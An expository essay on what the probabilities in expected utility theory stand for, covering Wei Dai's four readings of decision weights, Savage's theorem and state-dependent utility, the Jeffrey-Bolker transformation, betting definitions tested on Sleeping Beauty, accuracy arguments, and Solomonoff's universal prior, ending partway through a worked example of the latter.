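# Probability as belief or as decision weight, and the choice of a prior

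## What can the probabilities in a decision stand for?

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it does not know what its acts will lead to. In the standard form, expected utility theory, the agent rates how good each possible outcome is, multiplies that rating by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers rely on this method and usually take the probabilities to be degrees of belief. But a probability could instead measure how real a possibility is, or how much the agent cares about what happens in it, and the totals would be the same.

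An old question about probability in general lies behind this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats it as partly metaphysical. What kind of thing is the 30% in "a 30% chance of rain", or the 0.0004 probability that a radium atom decays within a year? The question is narrower for decisions, because the number has one definite role in them.

### Expected utility

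The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that job with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. She has two acts open to her, taking it and leaving it. Two states of the world lie outside her control: it rains, or it does not. Each act in each state leads to an outcome, and a number, the outcome's utility, measures how much she prefers it. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. The probability of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an act is then

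EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state) × U(outcome of that act in that state).

Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The two acts would tie if the probability of rain were one half, and below that she should leave the umbrella.

The utilities must represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes would be the same as before. But taking the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it would become the better act. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act is better.

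The walker's act neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it, so the same 0.6 applies whatever she chooses. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when an act is evidence about the state, but that dispute doesn't affect the umbrella case.

### Possible worlds and updating

"It rains" leaves out most details of the afternoon. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including every raindrop and everything before and after the walk. The state "it rains" is the set of all possible worlds in which it rains on this walk, and its probability of 0.6 is the sum of the probabilities of those worlds. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg gives three rules for probabilities: each lies between 0 and 1, the set of all possibilities has probability 1, and the probability of non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their individual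 probabilities.

A world's decision weight is the number by which an agent multiplies that world's utility when comparing options, however one interprets that number. (In prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, "decision weight" instead means a probability after human judgement has distorted it.) A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so calling the weights credences already commits one to a particular interpretation. An agent's prior is the set of weights it starts with, before taking any evidence into account.

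Evidence changes the weights. Suppose the walker listens to a forecaster who announces "dry" before 20% of the days that turn out rainy and before 90% of the days that stay dry. With rain at 0.6, the worlds fall into four groups:

| Worlds in which | Weight before the forecast | Weight after she hears "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| the forecast is "rain" and it rains | 0.48 | 0 |
| the forecast is "rain" and it stays dry | 0.04 | 0 |
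| the forecast is "dry" and it rains | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| the forecast is "dry" and it stays dry | 0.36 | 0.75 |

*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, describes the step between the two columns. An observer sets the probability of every world that the observation excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, keeping their ratios. Here 0.12 and 0.36 become 0.25 and 0.75, still one to three. This is Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a hypothesis H given data D is P(H and D) / P(D), or in this case 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, against 5 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

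She could have reached the same decision without updating. Before the forecast, she has four policies to choose from. By the prior weights, always taking the umbrella is worth 5, always leaving it is worth 4, taking it only after a forecast of "rain" is worth 6.2, and taking it only after "dry" is worth 2.8. The best policy includes leaving the umbrella when she hears "dry", which is also the best choice by the updated weights. Updateless decision theory is the proposal to always choose this way, by finding the policy that is best by the prior and following it instead of re-weighting worlds after each observation. The two methods usually agree, but Dai and others developed the proposal with cases in mind where they differ.

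### Four readings of the weights

The weights in this arithmetic can be interpreted in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey took the probabilities in expected utility to be an individual's degrees of belief, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took them to be objective chances. They could also be the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Chances suit coins and radium atoms, where a physical process inside the world produces the outcome, but they suit whole worlds less well, since nobody knows of a process outside all the worlds that selects among them.

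Dai asked the question about whole worlds in a later post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He lists four interpretations that he had held or considered, and says what troubles him about each.

On the reading Dai regards as mainstream, exactly one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. The walker's 0.6 is her confidence that the real world is one of the rainy ones. Dai finds it arbitrary that one world in particular should be real. He adds that most possible worlds are lifeless, so on this reading we are extraordinarily lucky to be alive. He also objects that we have no information about whatever process determined which world is real, so we have no basis for setting the weights. Only this last objection affects decisions. Anyone who is deliberating already knows that the real world contains life and has set the lifeless worlds to zero, so our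 luck may call for an explanation but doesn't change any choice.

Alternatively, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which of them one is in. The walker is 60% confident that she is in a rainy world. Before she has observed anything, though, she has no reason to think she is in one world rather than another. That would suggest equal weights, but Dai points out that the weights cannot all be equal.

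Infinitely many worlds, say one for each whole number, cannot all have the same weight if the weights must sum to 1. The total is infinite if the shared weight is positive, and zero if it is zero. A commenter under the post objected that equal weighting works for two coin flips, which have four outcomes at a quarter each. That is true, but Dai replied that even now, with all our observations, we cannot be sure that our world is finite.

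An agent can spread probability evenly over the numbers between 0 and 1, even though there are infinitely many of them, but what counts as "even" depends on the scale. Another commenter pointed out that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired one to one with all the real numbers, and that a distribution that is even on the first scale is uneven on the second. The agent therefore needs a way to choose the scale. Some theorists allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Weisberg warns that these lead into "tricky and unfamiliar territory".

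On the measure view, some worlds are more real than others, and a world's weight is how real it is, or how much of it there is. This quantity is also called "reality fluid". The walker's 0.6 is then the rainy worlds' share of all reality, whatever she believes. Dai thinks this view has the same problems as the one-world reading. Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and before observing anything we know nothing about the process that determines how real each world is.

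On the last view, the caring view, all possible worlds are real and a weight expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in each. A weight in a decision only multiplies a utility, and a degree of concern can do that as well as a degree of belief can. David Matolcsi (2026) describes his own umbrella decisions similarly in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Carrying an umbrella helps the versions of himself in worlds where it will rain and inconveniences the versions in worlds where it will not, so he needs some way to weigh the two groups against each other. On the caring view, the walker's 0.6 and 0.4 are the weights for these two groups.

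Updating seems hard to explain if weights measure care. When the walker hears "dry", the weight of every world with a forecast of "rain" drops to zero, but it would be odd if hearing a forecast made her stop caring about the people in those worlds. A commenter raised this objection using an altruist who learns that a coin landed tails in her world but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. The suggested answer was that a weight reflects influence as well as care. What the walker does on hearing "dry" makes no difference in the worlds where she hears "rain", so she can leave those worlds out of this sum and still care about them as much as before.

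Dai acknowledges that the caring view faces his complaint too, since it seems arbitrary to care about some worlds more than others. He suggests that this may be less of a problem because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also describes the move less favourably, as putting one more hard problem under "values", where it may never be solved.

### Why a prior cannot express total ignorance

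Arbitrariness appears in all four lists of troubles, and Dai turns it into a general argument. A prior is supposed to represent an agent's state before it has observed anything, so it ought to represent total ignorance. But a prior has to be some definite assignment of weights, and anyone who inspects it can extract information from it. An agent that knew nothing could not have put that information in.

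Even a prior that gives one half to "rain" and one half to "no rain" presupposes that these are the two possibilities to count. A commenter's lottery example shows why this matters. "I win" and "I do not win" are also two possibilities, but nobody gives them half each, because "I do not win" covers millions of separate cases in which somebody else wins. The commenter wanted to keep equal weighting by applying it to the most basic physical events, but an agent without observations does not know what those events are.

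Dai's example is a universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis a weight that halves with each extra bit in its program. Program length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. The weights therefore contain information about which machine was chosen, even though the prior looks as neutral as a prior could be. This raises the question of where that information came from.

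Dai accepts that people start out with information, because evolution has built useful expectations into their genes, but denies that this solves the problem of choosing a prior. If we have grounds for trusting those expectations, it must be because evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, discarding what failed and keeping what fitted. Our inborn prior is then roughly the result of an update, and the real prior is whatever that process started from a few billion years ago. That starting point still has to express total ignorance.

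The first step is probably the weakest, since someone could deny that a prior must express ignorance and say that it is simply where an agent happens to begin. But they would then be accepting that the prior is arbitrary, which is a problem if the weights are beliefs. Matolcsi imagines being told that there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Although he finds it appealing to think of probabilities as subjective, he would not accept this estimate as he would a preference for chocolate over vanilla, because it seems wrong. If one starting point is as good as another, it is hard to say what is wrong with the estimate.

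For this reason, Dai leans towards the caring view, which he calls the reading "most tolerant of arbitrariness". An arbitrary belief is defective because beliefs are supposed to match how things are, but it is ordinary to care about things arbitrarily. Most people care more about their own town than about a distant one and do not think they need evidence to justify it. Updateless decision theory gives him a further reason. He regards expected utility with Bayesian updating as an approximation to this theory that works in most situations. An updateless agent keeps its prior weights after every observation, which is easier to understand if the weights represent what it cares about than if they represent what it believes.

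The argument supports only a leaning. Tolerating the arbitrariness in a reading makes it comfortable to hold but doesn't make it true. Someone content with arbitrary beliefs could keep the one-world reading and be no worse off.

### What the weights mean, and which weights to use

What the weights mean and which weights an agent should use are separate questions. Two walkers can agree that the weights are beliefs but disagree about the numbers. If one puts rain at 0.6 and the other at 0.3, then with the utilities above, only the first takes an umbrella. Two other walkers can both use 0.6, one as a belief and the other as a degree of care, and both take an umbrella. Weisberg makes a similar distinction for Bayesian theories in general, between what the probabilities represent and which probabilistic rules are right, though his rules include those for updating as well as those for priors.

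Some readers of Dai's post doubted that the question about meaning had any content. One proposed that the four readings differ only in how they use the word "real". If "real" means "belonging to the world I am in", there is one real world and the weights are beliefs about which it is. If it means "possible", all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about where one is. If it means "likely", the result is the measure view, and if it means "important to me", the result is the caring view. Another reader asked how anyone would behave differently after learning which reading was correct, and saw no need for an interpretation if nobody would.

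Dai replied that the readings suggest different approaches to finding the right prior and to decision theory. If the weights are beliefs, an argument for one prior over another has to give some reason to think that the world, or one's place in it, is more likely to be one way than another. If they are degrees of care, he thinks rationality has no part in choosing them, and the choice is a matter for moral philosophy, as the choice of utilities already is.

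## Can choices show what an agent believes apart from what it values?

An observer cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its choices. Comparisons between acts depend only on the products of weight and utility, so the observer can work out those products from the choices, but not the two factors. The observer therefore cannot use the choices to compare the readings of the weights.

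### Two walkers with the same choices

Suppose the walker with the umbrella thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. As before, taking the umbrella has utility 5 in either weather, and leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. She now also owns a raincoat, and wearing it has utility 4 in rain and 8 in dry weather. The raincoat has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking the umbrella or going without either, so she wears the raincoat.

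A second walker gives rain a weight of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2. Each outcome in rain has 0.625 times the utility for her that it has for the first walker, and each outcome in dry weather has 2.5 times. Her total for the coat is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 20, which is again 6, and her totals for the other two acts are again 5. Offering the two women more acts would not help to tell them apart. Any act would have the same total for both women, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the first walker's weight for each state.

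Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general recipe, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. If we pick a positive number for each state, divide the utilities in that state by it, multiply the state's probability by it, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, the ranking of acts stays the same. Using 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather turns the first walker's probabilities and utilities into the second's, and other numbers would give rain any weight strictly between 0 and 1.

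Some economists are content with the products of probability and utility, which are enough to predict most of what an agent will do. But sometimes we want to know the belief itself. Baccelli imagines asking a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. She expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it badly wrong.

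### How Savage gets a single probability

Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that preferences that meet certain conditions determine a unique probability for each event. He starts with a choice between bets. If someone prefers $100 to nothing, and would rather receive it if it rains than if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Enough such comparisons rank all events by likelihood.

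We can turn the order into numbers by comparing events with draws from a lottery. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn, and the agent doesn't care which ticket she bets on. If she finds a prize for rain exactly as attractive as the same prize for drawing one of the first sixty tickets, rain has probability 0.6 for her. Savage's proof uses finer and finer divisions of this sort, which is why he needs infinitely many states.

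The method works only if the prize adds the same utility in every state. Two of Savage's postulates partly ensure this. His third requires that someone who prefers one prize to another does so in every state that makes any difference to her. His fourth requires that the event she would rather bet on stays the same whatever the prize. Neither ensures that $100 adds as much utility in rain as in dry weather. Savage gets his unique probability by assuming that each prize has the same utility in every state. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* makes the related point that such theorems derive an order of confidence from preferences, and that the probability is unique only relative to that order.

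### Mr Smith's wife

The economist Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a private letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, a man's wife must have an operation that he thinks she is as likely to survive as not. He would still rather win $100 if she survives than if a fair coin lands heads, because money would be worth much less to him without her. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the same prize has a different utility in different states.

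Baccelli considers four versions of the husband, now called Mr Smith. All four value money in proportion to its amount if the operation succeeds, but they differ in how they value it if the operation fails.

One husband would become cautious about money if his wife died in an operation. His utility for a sum would then be its square root, whereas if the operation succeeded it would be the sum itself. He thinks success and failure equally likely. He can bet for a prize of $100 either on failure or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. He prefers the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. With a prize of $9 he switches to failure, because 0.1 × 9 is 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 is 1.5. Switching bets when only the prize changes violates the fourth postulate, so an observer can at least see that something is wrong. The husband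 is not irrational, since his attitude to risk just depends on whether his wife is alive.

Another husband would turn ascetic if the operation failed and prefer less money to more. He would rather bet on an impossible event than on failure, which violates the third postulate. A husband devastated by failure would not care about money at all. His choices satisfy all the postulates, but Savage's method gives failure a probability of zero, even if he thinks it as likely as success.

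The case of the downhearted husband is probably the strongest objection to the method, because nothing about his choices looks unusual. He thinks success and failure equally likely, but a dollar would be worth half as much to him after a failure. Beforehand, a dollar paid on success is therefore worth 0.5 to him and a dollar paid on failure 0.25. From these values, Savage's method gives success a probability of 2/3 and failure 1/3, which misstates his beliefs even though he satisfies every postulate.

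The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) how arbitrary the choice of steady unit can be. In their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in a third, and an agent is indifferent about which state she would receive a dollar in. Her choices imply a probability of 1/3 for each state if a dollar is worth the same to her in all three, but probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27 if a yen is. Both accounts fit her choices equally well, so an observer would need a reason from outside those choices to prefer one currency as the unit.

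Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully. The husband wins either "$100 and my wife is alive" or "$100 and my wife is dead", and each of these can have a fixed utility. But Savage's method makes the agent rank every assignment of prizes to states, including one that delivers "$100 and my wife is alive" in the states where she dies. Savage was willing to consider such cases, and wrote that he would not mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. Baccelli objects that the redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money varies with a person's health.

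Karni and another economist, David Schmeidler, found a way to recover the husband's beliefs by also asking him to rank imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states the probabilities of its outcomes, so his own opinion about the operation doesn't affect the ranking, which shows how much money matters to him in each state. For the downhearted husband, money matters twice as much if the operation succeeds as if it fails. His real bets also favour success by two to one, and dividing one ratio by the other gives even odds, which is what he believes. The method can show that the devastated husband ignores failure because he wouldn't care about money in that state, not because he thinks failure is impossible, but it cannot recover the probability he assigns to it.

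Nobody can offer these lotteries, since no experimenter can set the probability that the wife survives. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler also consider the case without the additional questions. They keep to Savage's framework but let utility depend on events, and find that the probabilities are no longer unique. They then need a separate economic reason to choose one.

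### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Savage's impossible acts arise because he treats states and prizes as separate things that can be combined at will. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids them by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. An agent has a probability P(X) for each proposition X and a desirability V(X), which is roughly how welcome the news that X is true would be. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

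V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of "X or Y" is thus an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far an agent's preferences between propositions determine P and V. Another pair, P' and V', gives the same ranking whenever

P'(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V'(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for constants a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. To keep the order of preference, ad − bc must be greater than zero. To keep the new probabilities positive, cV(X) + d must be greater than zero for every X with positive probability. Finally, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition that is true in every possible world, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

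The formulas work because the probability P and the product PV both add up over mutually exclusive propositions. The new probability P' is cPV + dP, and the new product P'V' is aPV + bP, so these add up as well. The LessWrong post *Probability is real and value is complex* represents each proposition as an arrow with two coordinates. Rotating all the arrows together changes how much of each counts as probability and how much as preference, a freedom the post calls "wiggle room".

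For a small case, suppose that a walk can turn out badly, middling or well, and set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1:

| Outcome | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| middling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |

The original agent thinks a good walk and a bad walk are equally likely, and considers the bad one as far below middling as the good one is above it. The new agent thinks a good walk is three times as likely as a bad one, but considers the bad one three times as far below middling as the good one is above it. Both are indifferent between learning that the walk will be middling and learning that it will be either good or bad, and they agree on every other comparison too.

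This freedom is narrower than the one in Karni's recipe. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. The freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since c must then be zero to keep all the probabilities positive. For agents whose desirabilities are bounded, the philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), supplements preferences with the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. This secures a unique probability, but it takes beliefs as given instead of extracting them from preferences.

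### Weights as terms of trade

An agent might not start with any weights at all. She might only want to avoid policies that are needlessly bad. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Here are five policies for the walk, with two kinds of world:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Best when the weight of rain is |
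|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.75 or more |
| wear the raincoat | 4 | 8 | between 1/3 and 0.75 |
| wear a hat | 1 | 9 | never |
| go without anything | 0 | 10 | 1/3 or less |
| take a broken umbrella | 2 | 6 | never |

The raincoat dominates the broken umbrella. Only a mixture of policies dominates the hat. If the walker takes the coat with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7, she gets 1.2 on average in rain and 9.4 in dry weather. Each of the remaining three policies is best for some range of weights.

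The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that this holds generally, a result now called the complete class theorem. In the simplest version, there are finitely many worlds and policies, and the agent may randomise. Every undominated policy then maximises a weighted sum of utilities across worlds for some non-negative weights, not all zero. Conversely, a policy that maximises such a sum with all weights positive is never dominated.

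The reason is geometrical. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other. The policies and their mixtures form a convex region, and the undominated ones lie along its upper right edge. Any point on that edge lies on a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

These weights are an exchange rate between utility in rainy worlds and utility in dry ones. Compared with going without anything, the walker who wears the coat gives up 2 units in dry worlds for 4 in rainy ones. She declines to give up 3 units in dry worlds for the 1 unit the umbrella would add in rainy ones. So to her, a unit in rain is worth between half a unit and 3 units in dry weather. The table gives the same range as 1/3 to 0.75, with the weights scaled to sum to 1.

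An agent also has to use the same exchange rate in all her decisions. Suppose that in the morning she gives up 2 units in dry worlds to gain 1 in rainy ones, and in the afternoon she gives up 1 in rainy worlds to gain 1 in dry ones. Over the day she has lost 1 unit in dry worlds and gained nothing in rainy ones. The theorem rules this out because it applies to her whole policy, which covers every decision she will face.

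The proof doesn't require the weights to be beliefs. Someone who thinks only one world is real can read 0.6 as her confidence that it rains there. A planner dividing a budget between two real towns, one rainy and one dry, faces the same table and the same edge, but for the planner 0.6 is how much the rainy town counts. The theorem therefore supports having consistent weights without favouring either reading. It also doesn't separate weights from utilities. Doubling every utility in the dry column leaves the same policies undominated, but the weight of dry worlds relative to rainy ones must then halve for the same policies to remain best.

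### Defining probability by bets

Another approach, which Matolcsi tries in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is to accept that probabilities come from choices and look for the right bet. His probability for an event is the odds at which he would be equally willing to bet for or against it. If he trusts a forecast of a 37% chance of rain, he will bet on rain at 30% odds but not at 40%.

Choices between bets for money may not show what someone believes, because the money's value can depend on the event being bet on, as in Mr Smith's case. To find out whether someone gives hyperinflation more than a 10% chance, we might ask whether she would prefer a dollar if it doesn't happen or ten dollars if it does. But ten dollars would buy almost nothing during hyperinflation, so she could think it quite likely and still choose the single dollar. Matolcsi adds that a dollar matters less to someone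 who is going to be rich.

Matolcsi therefore considers bets on experiences. For him, an event has a probability of 10% if he is indifferent between savouring a piece of chocolate if the event happens and savouring one if a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.10. He can use chocolate for these bets because hyperinflation doesn't change its taste, as it does the value of money. He tests this definition on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who cannot tell how often she has been in her present situation.

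Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally probable. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads 1/2 before she fell asleep, and she knew that she would wake up whatever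 happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. On Lewis's answer, "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" get 1/4 each, which has the awkward consequence that if Beauty then learns it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

Monetary bets imply a particular probability only once the payout rule is fixed. Suppose Beauty bets at every awakening, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. Half the time the coin lands heads and she wins $2, and half the time it lands tails and she loses $1 at each of two awakenings. She breaks even on average, so these odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads. If only one bet counts in each run of the experiment, she breaks even when the possible win and loss are equal, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2.

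With chocolate, the answer depends on Beauty's views about forgotten pleasures. At each awakening she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number falls below p. Let one piece be worth 1. Let two identical pieces in the same experiment, the first of them forgotten, be worth 1 + k, where k lies between 0 and 1. If she always bets on heads, the expected value is 1/2. If she always bets on the random number, she gets a piece with probability p after heads. After tails she gets exactly one piece with probability 2p(1 − p) and two with probability p². The expected value is therefore

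½p + ½[2p(1 − p) + (1 + k)p²] = ½[3p − (1 − k)p²].

Beauty is indifferent when 3p − (1 − k)p² = 1. If the second piece is worth as much to her as the first, k is 1 and p is 1/3. If it is worth half as much, k is 1/2 and p is about 0.354. If it adds nothing, k is 0 and p is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Her "probability of heads" can therefore vary across this range while her opinion about the coin stays the same. Matolcsi expects similar problems whenever people reason about copies of themselves, as they do with simulations and infinite universes.

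His cleanest prize is a happy planet that appears very far away and that nothing on Earth affects. It is worth as much during hyperinflation as at any other time. On his view, two happy planets are twice as good as one, so Beauty's odds return to 1/3. But even this prize doesn't work for some bets. If the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If the bet is about how many alien civilisations exist, one more planet may be worth less in a universe already full of life.

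The planet is a good prize if it has the same value wherever it appears, which is what Savage wanted from a prize. Someone who holds the caring view can deny that it does. If she cares more about what happens in simple worlds than in complicated ones, a planet in a simple world is worth more to her, and her odds reflect how much she cares. A commenter suggested using a fixed amount of utility as the prize instead, but giving equal utility in different worlds requires already knowing how to compare utilities between them.

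Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain. For these questions, he takes the planet bet and assumes a material world outside any simulation. For stranger questions, he refuses to give a number and asks which action or bet is at issue.

### Beliefs that do more than guide choices

Matolcsi doubts that a probability is anything more than how one would bet. He counts even anticipating an event as a bet, because the time spent on it is wasted if the event doesn't happen, and he counts being surprised as losing that bet. The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey, who described a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Elliott 2019, *Betting against the Zen Monk*). Realists about belief think this leaves something out, because they hold that a credence is a real psychological state that helps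 to cause choices and also has other effects.

In 2000, Lyle Zynda gave the realists a reason not to rely on theorems like Savage's. We can replace the probability p that such a theorem attributes to the walker with b = 9p + 1. If p is 0.6 for rain, b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. She could then score each option by multiplying each utility by b, subtracting that utility, and adding up the results. The umbrella scores 45 and leaving it scores 36, nine times the original totals of 5 and 4. She makes the same choices, but her b values break the rules of probability. So her choices alone cannot show that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

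*Realism and representations in decision theory* compares 9p + 1 with several other transformations, including 10p and a curve that bends p slightly without changing the order. Some of these arguably just relabel the same beliefs, as Fahrenheit relabels Celsius. That seems fair for 9p + 1, which still ranks rain above dry weather. But relabeling can't explain the difference between the two walkers in raincoats, because one thinks rain is as likely as dry weather and the other thinks it is four times as likely.

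Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) attacked the link with preferences more directly. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences, yet seems able to think rain more likely than snow. If a degree of belief consisted in a pattern of preferences, the monk could have no degrees of belief. Elliott defends the preference-centred approach against such cases. A defender could say, for instance, that the monk is in a state that guides preferences in people who have them. But this reply already treats belief as distinct from the monk's own preferences, which is most of what a realist claims.

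Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) raised a different worry about defining an agent's credences and utilities as whatever numbers make her choices maximise expected utility. On that definition, anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates maximises expected utility automatically, so the advice to do so is empty. They also pointed out that real people regularly violate the postulates, so the theorems don't supply credences for them, even though people plainly have beliefs of varying strength.

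If the realists are right, there is a fact about which of the two walkers expects rain. Their preparations would not reveal it, because the second walker thinks dry weather unlikely but cares a great deal about what happens in it, so she would spend as much time planning for it as the first. But one could ask them what they expect, and the second walker might sincerely give a different answer from the first, or be more startled by sunshine. This evidence is less useful for weights on whole possible worlds, about which people have few settled feelings of confidence to report.

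### Accuracy without bets

Realists also need to explain why credences should follow the rules of probability if bets are not the reason. Joyce proposed in 1998 that the reason is accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true proposition and to 0 for a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares these distances and adds them up.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Her Brier score, on which lower is more accurate, is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5 in each, she would score 0.50 either way, so her credences are less accurate than an available alternative in every possible world. Joyce showed that credences that break the rules of probability always have this defect under suitable measures of accuracy, and that credences that obey the rules never have it under the Brier score.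 The argument involves no money and no preferences between prizes.

The argument doesn't determine which prior to use. A credence of 0.6 in rain is more accurate than 0.3 if it rains and less accurate if it doesn't, so neither dominates the other. Choosing between them requires weighing accuracy in rainy worlds against accuracy in dry ones, and the weights this requires are of the kind the argument was supposed to justify.

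Sleeping Beauty shows how much this can matter. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton (2005) asked which credence in heads would minimise her expected inaccuracy. Adding up the inaccuracy of all her awakenings gives an expected total of ½(1 − q)² + ½ × 2q², where q is her credence, and the best q is 1/3. Averaging over the awakenings in each run removes the factor of 2, and the best q is then 1/2. As with the chocolate, Beauty has to decide whether a repeated awakening counts twice.

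If only one world is real, a credence about tomorrow's rain has a single fact to match. If all possible worlds are real, it rains in some and stays dry in others, so a realist has to say which world's weather the credence is about.

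## What is a universal prior, and when does its reference machine stop mattering?

Neither the complete class theorem nor the accuracy argument determines which prior an agent should use. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior for predicting data of any kind. It gives more weight to data that a short computer program can produce. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can affect the predictions.

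### Random bits on a universal machine

We start by writing the observations as a string of 0s and 1s. The walker could write 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry day, and a longer string could record everything she ever sees. Predicting the future then means predicting the next bit. The same observations can be encoded in many ways, and Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the choice of encoding could already affect the result.

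A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program written for any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal machine, called the reference machine, that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and prints its output on another, without erasing what it has printed.

Now suppose that coin flips supply the bits on the input tape. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its chance. The universal prior M(x) of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a sum:

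M(x) = the sum, over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x, of 2^−(length of p).

A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count a program again for every way of adding unused bits to it.

We predict by updating with Bayes' rule, as the walker did after hearing the forecast. After we see the data x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 is x followed by a 0.

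On an invented machine, only three programs can print ten 0s in a row. One prints 0 forever and is 5 bits long. Another prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, and is 12 bits long. The third is a 4-bit instruction to copy whatever bits follow it, so printing ten 0s takes 14 bits. The table multiplies all weights by 2^15 to avoid fractions.

| Program | Bits needed for ten 0s | Weight after ten 0s | Part that prints 0 next | Part that prints 1 next |
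|---|---|---|---|---|
| prints 0 forever | 5 | 1024 | 1024 | 0 |
| prints ten 0s, then 1s | 12 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| copies the bits after it | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of another 0 is 1025/1034, or about 99.1%.

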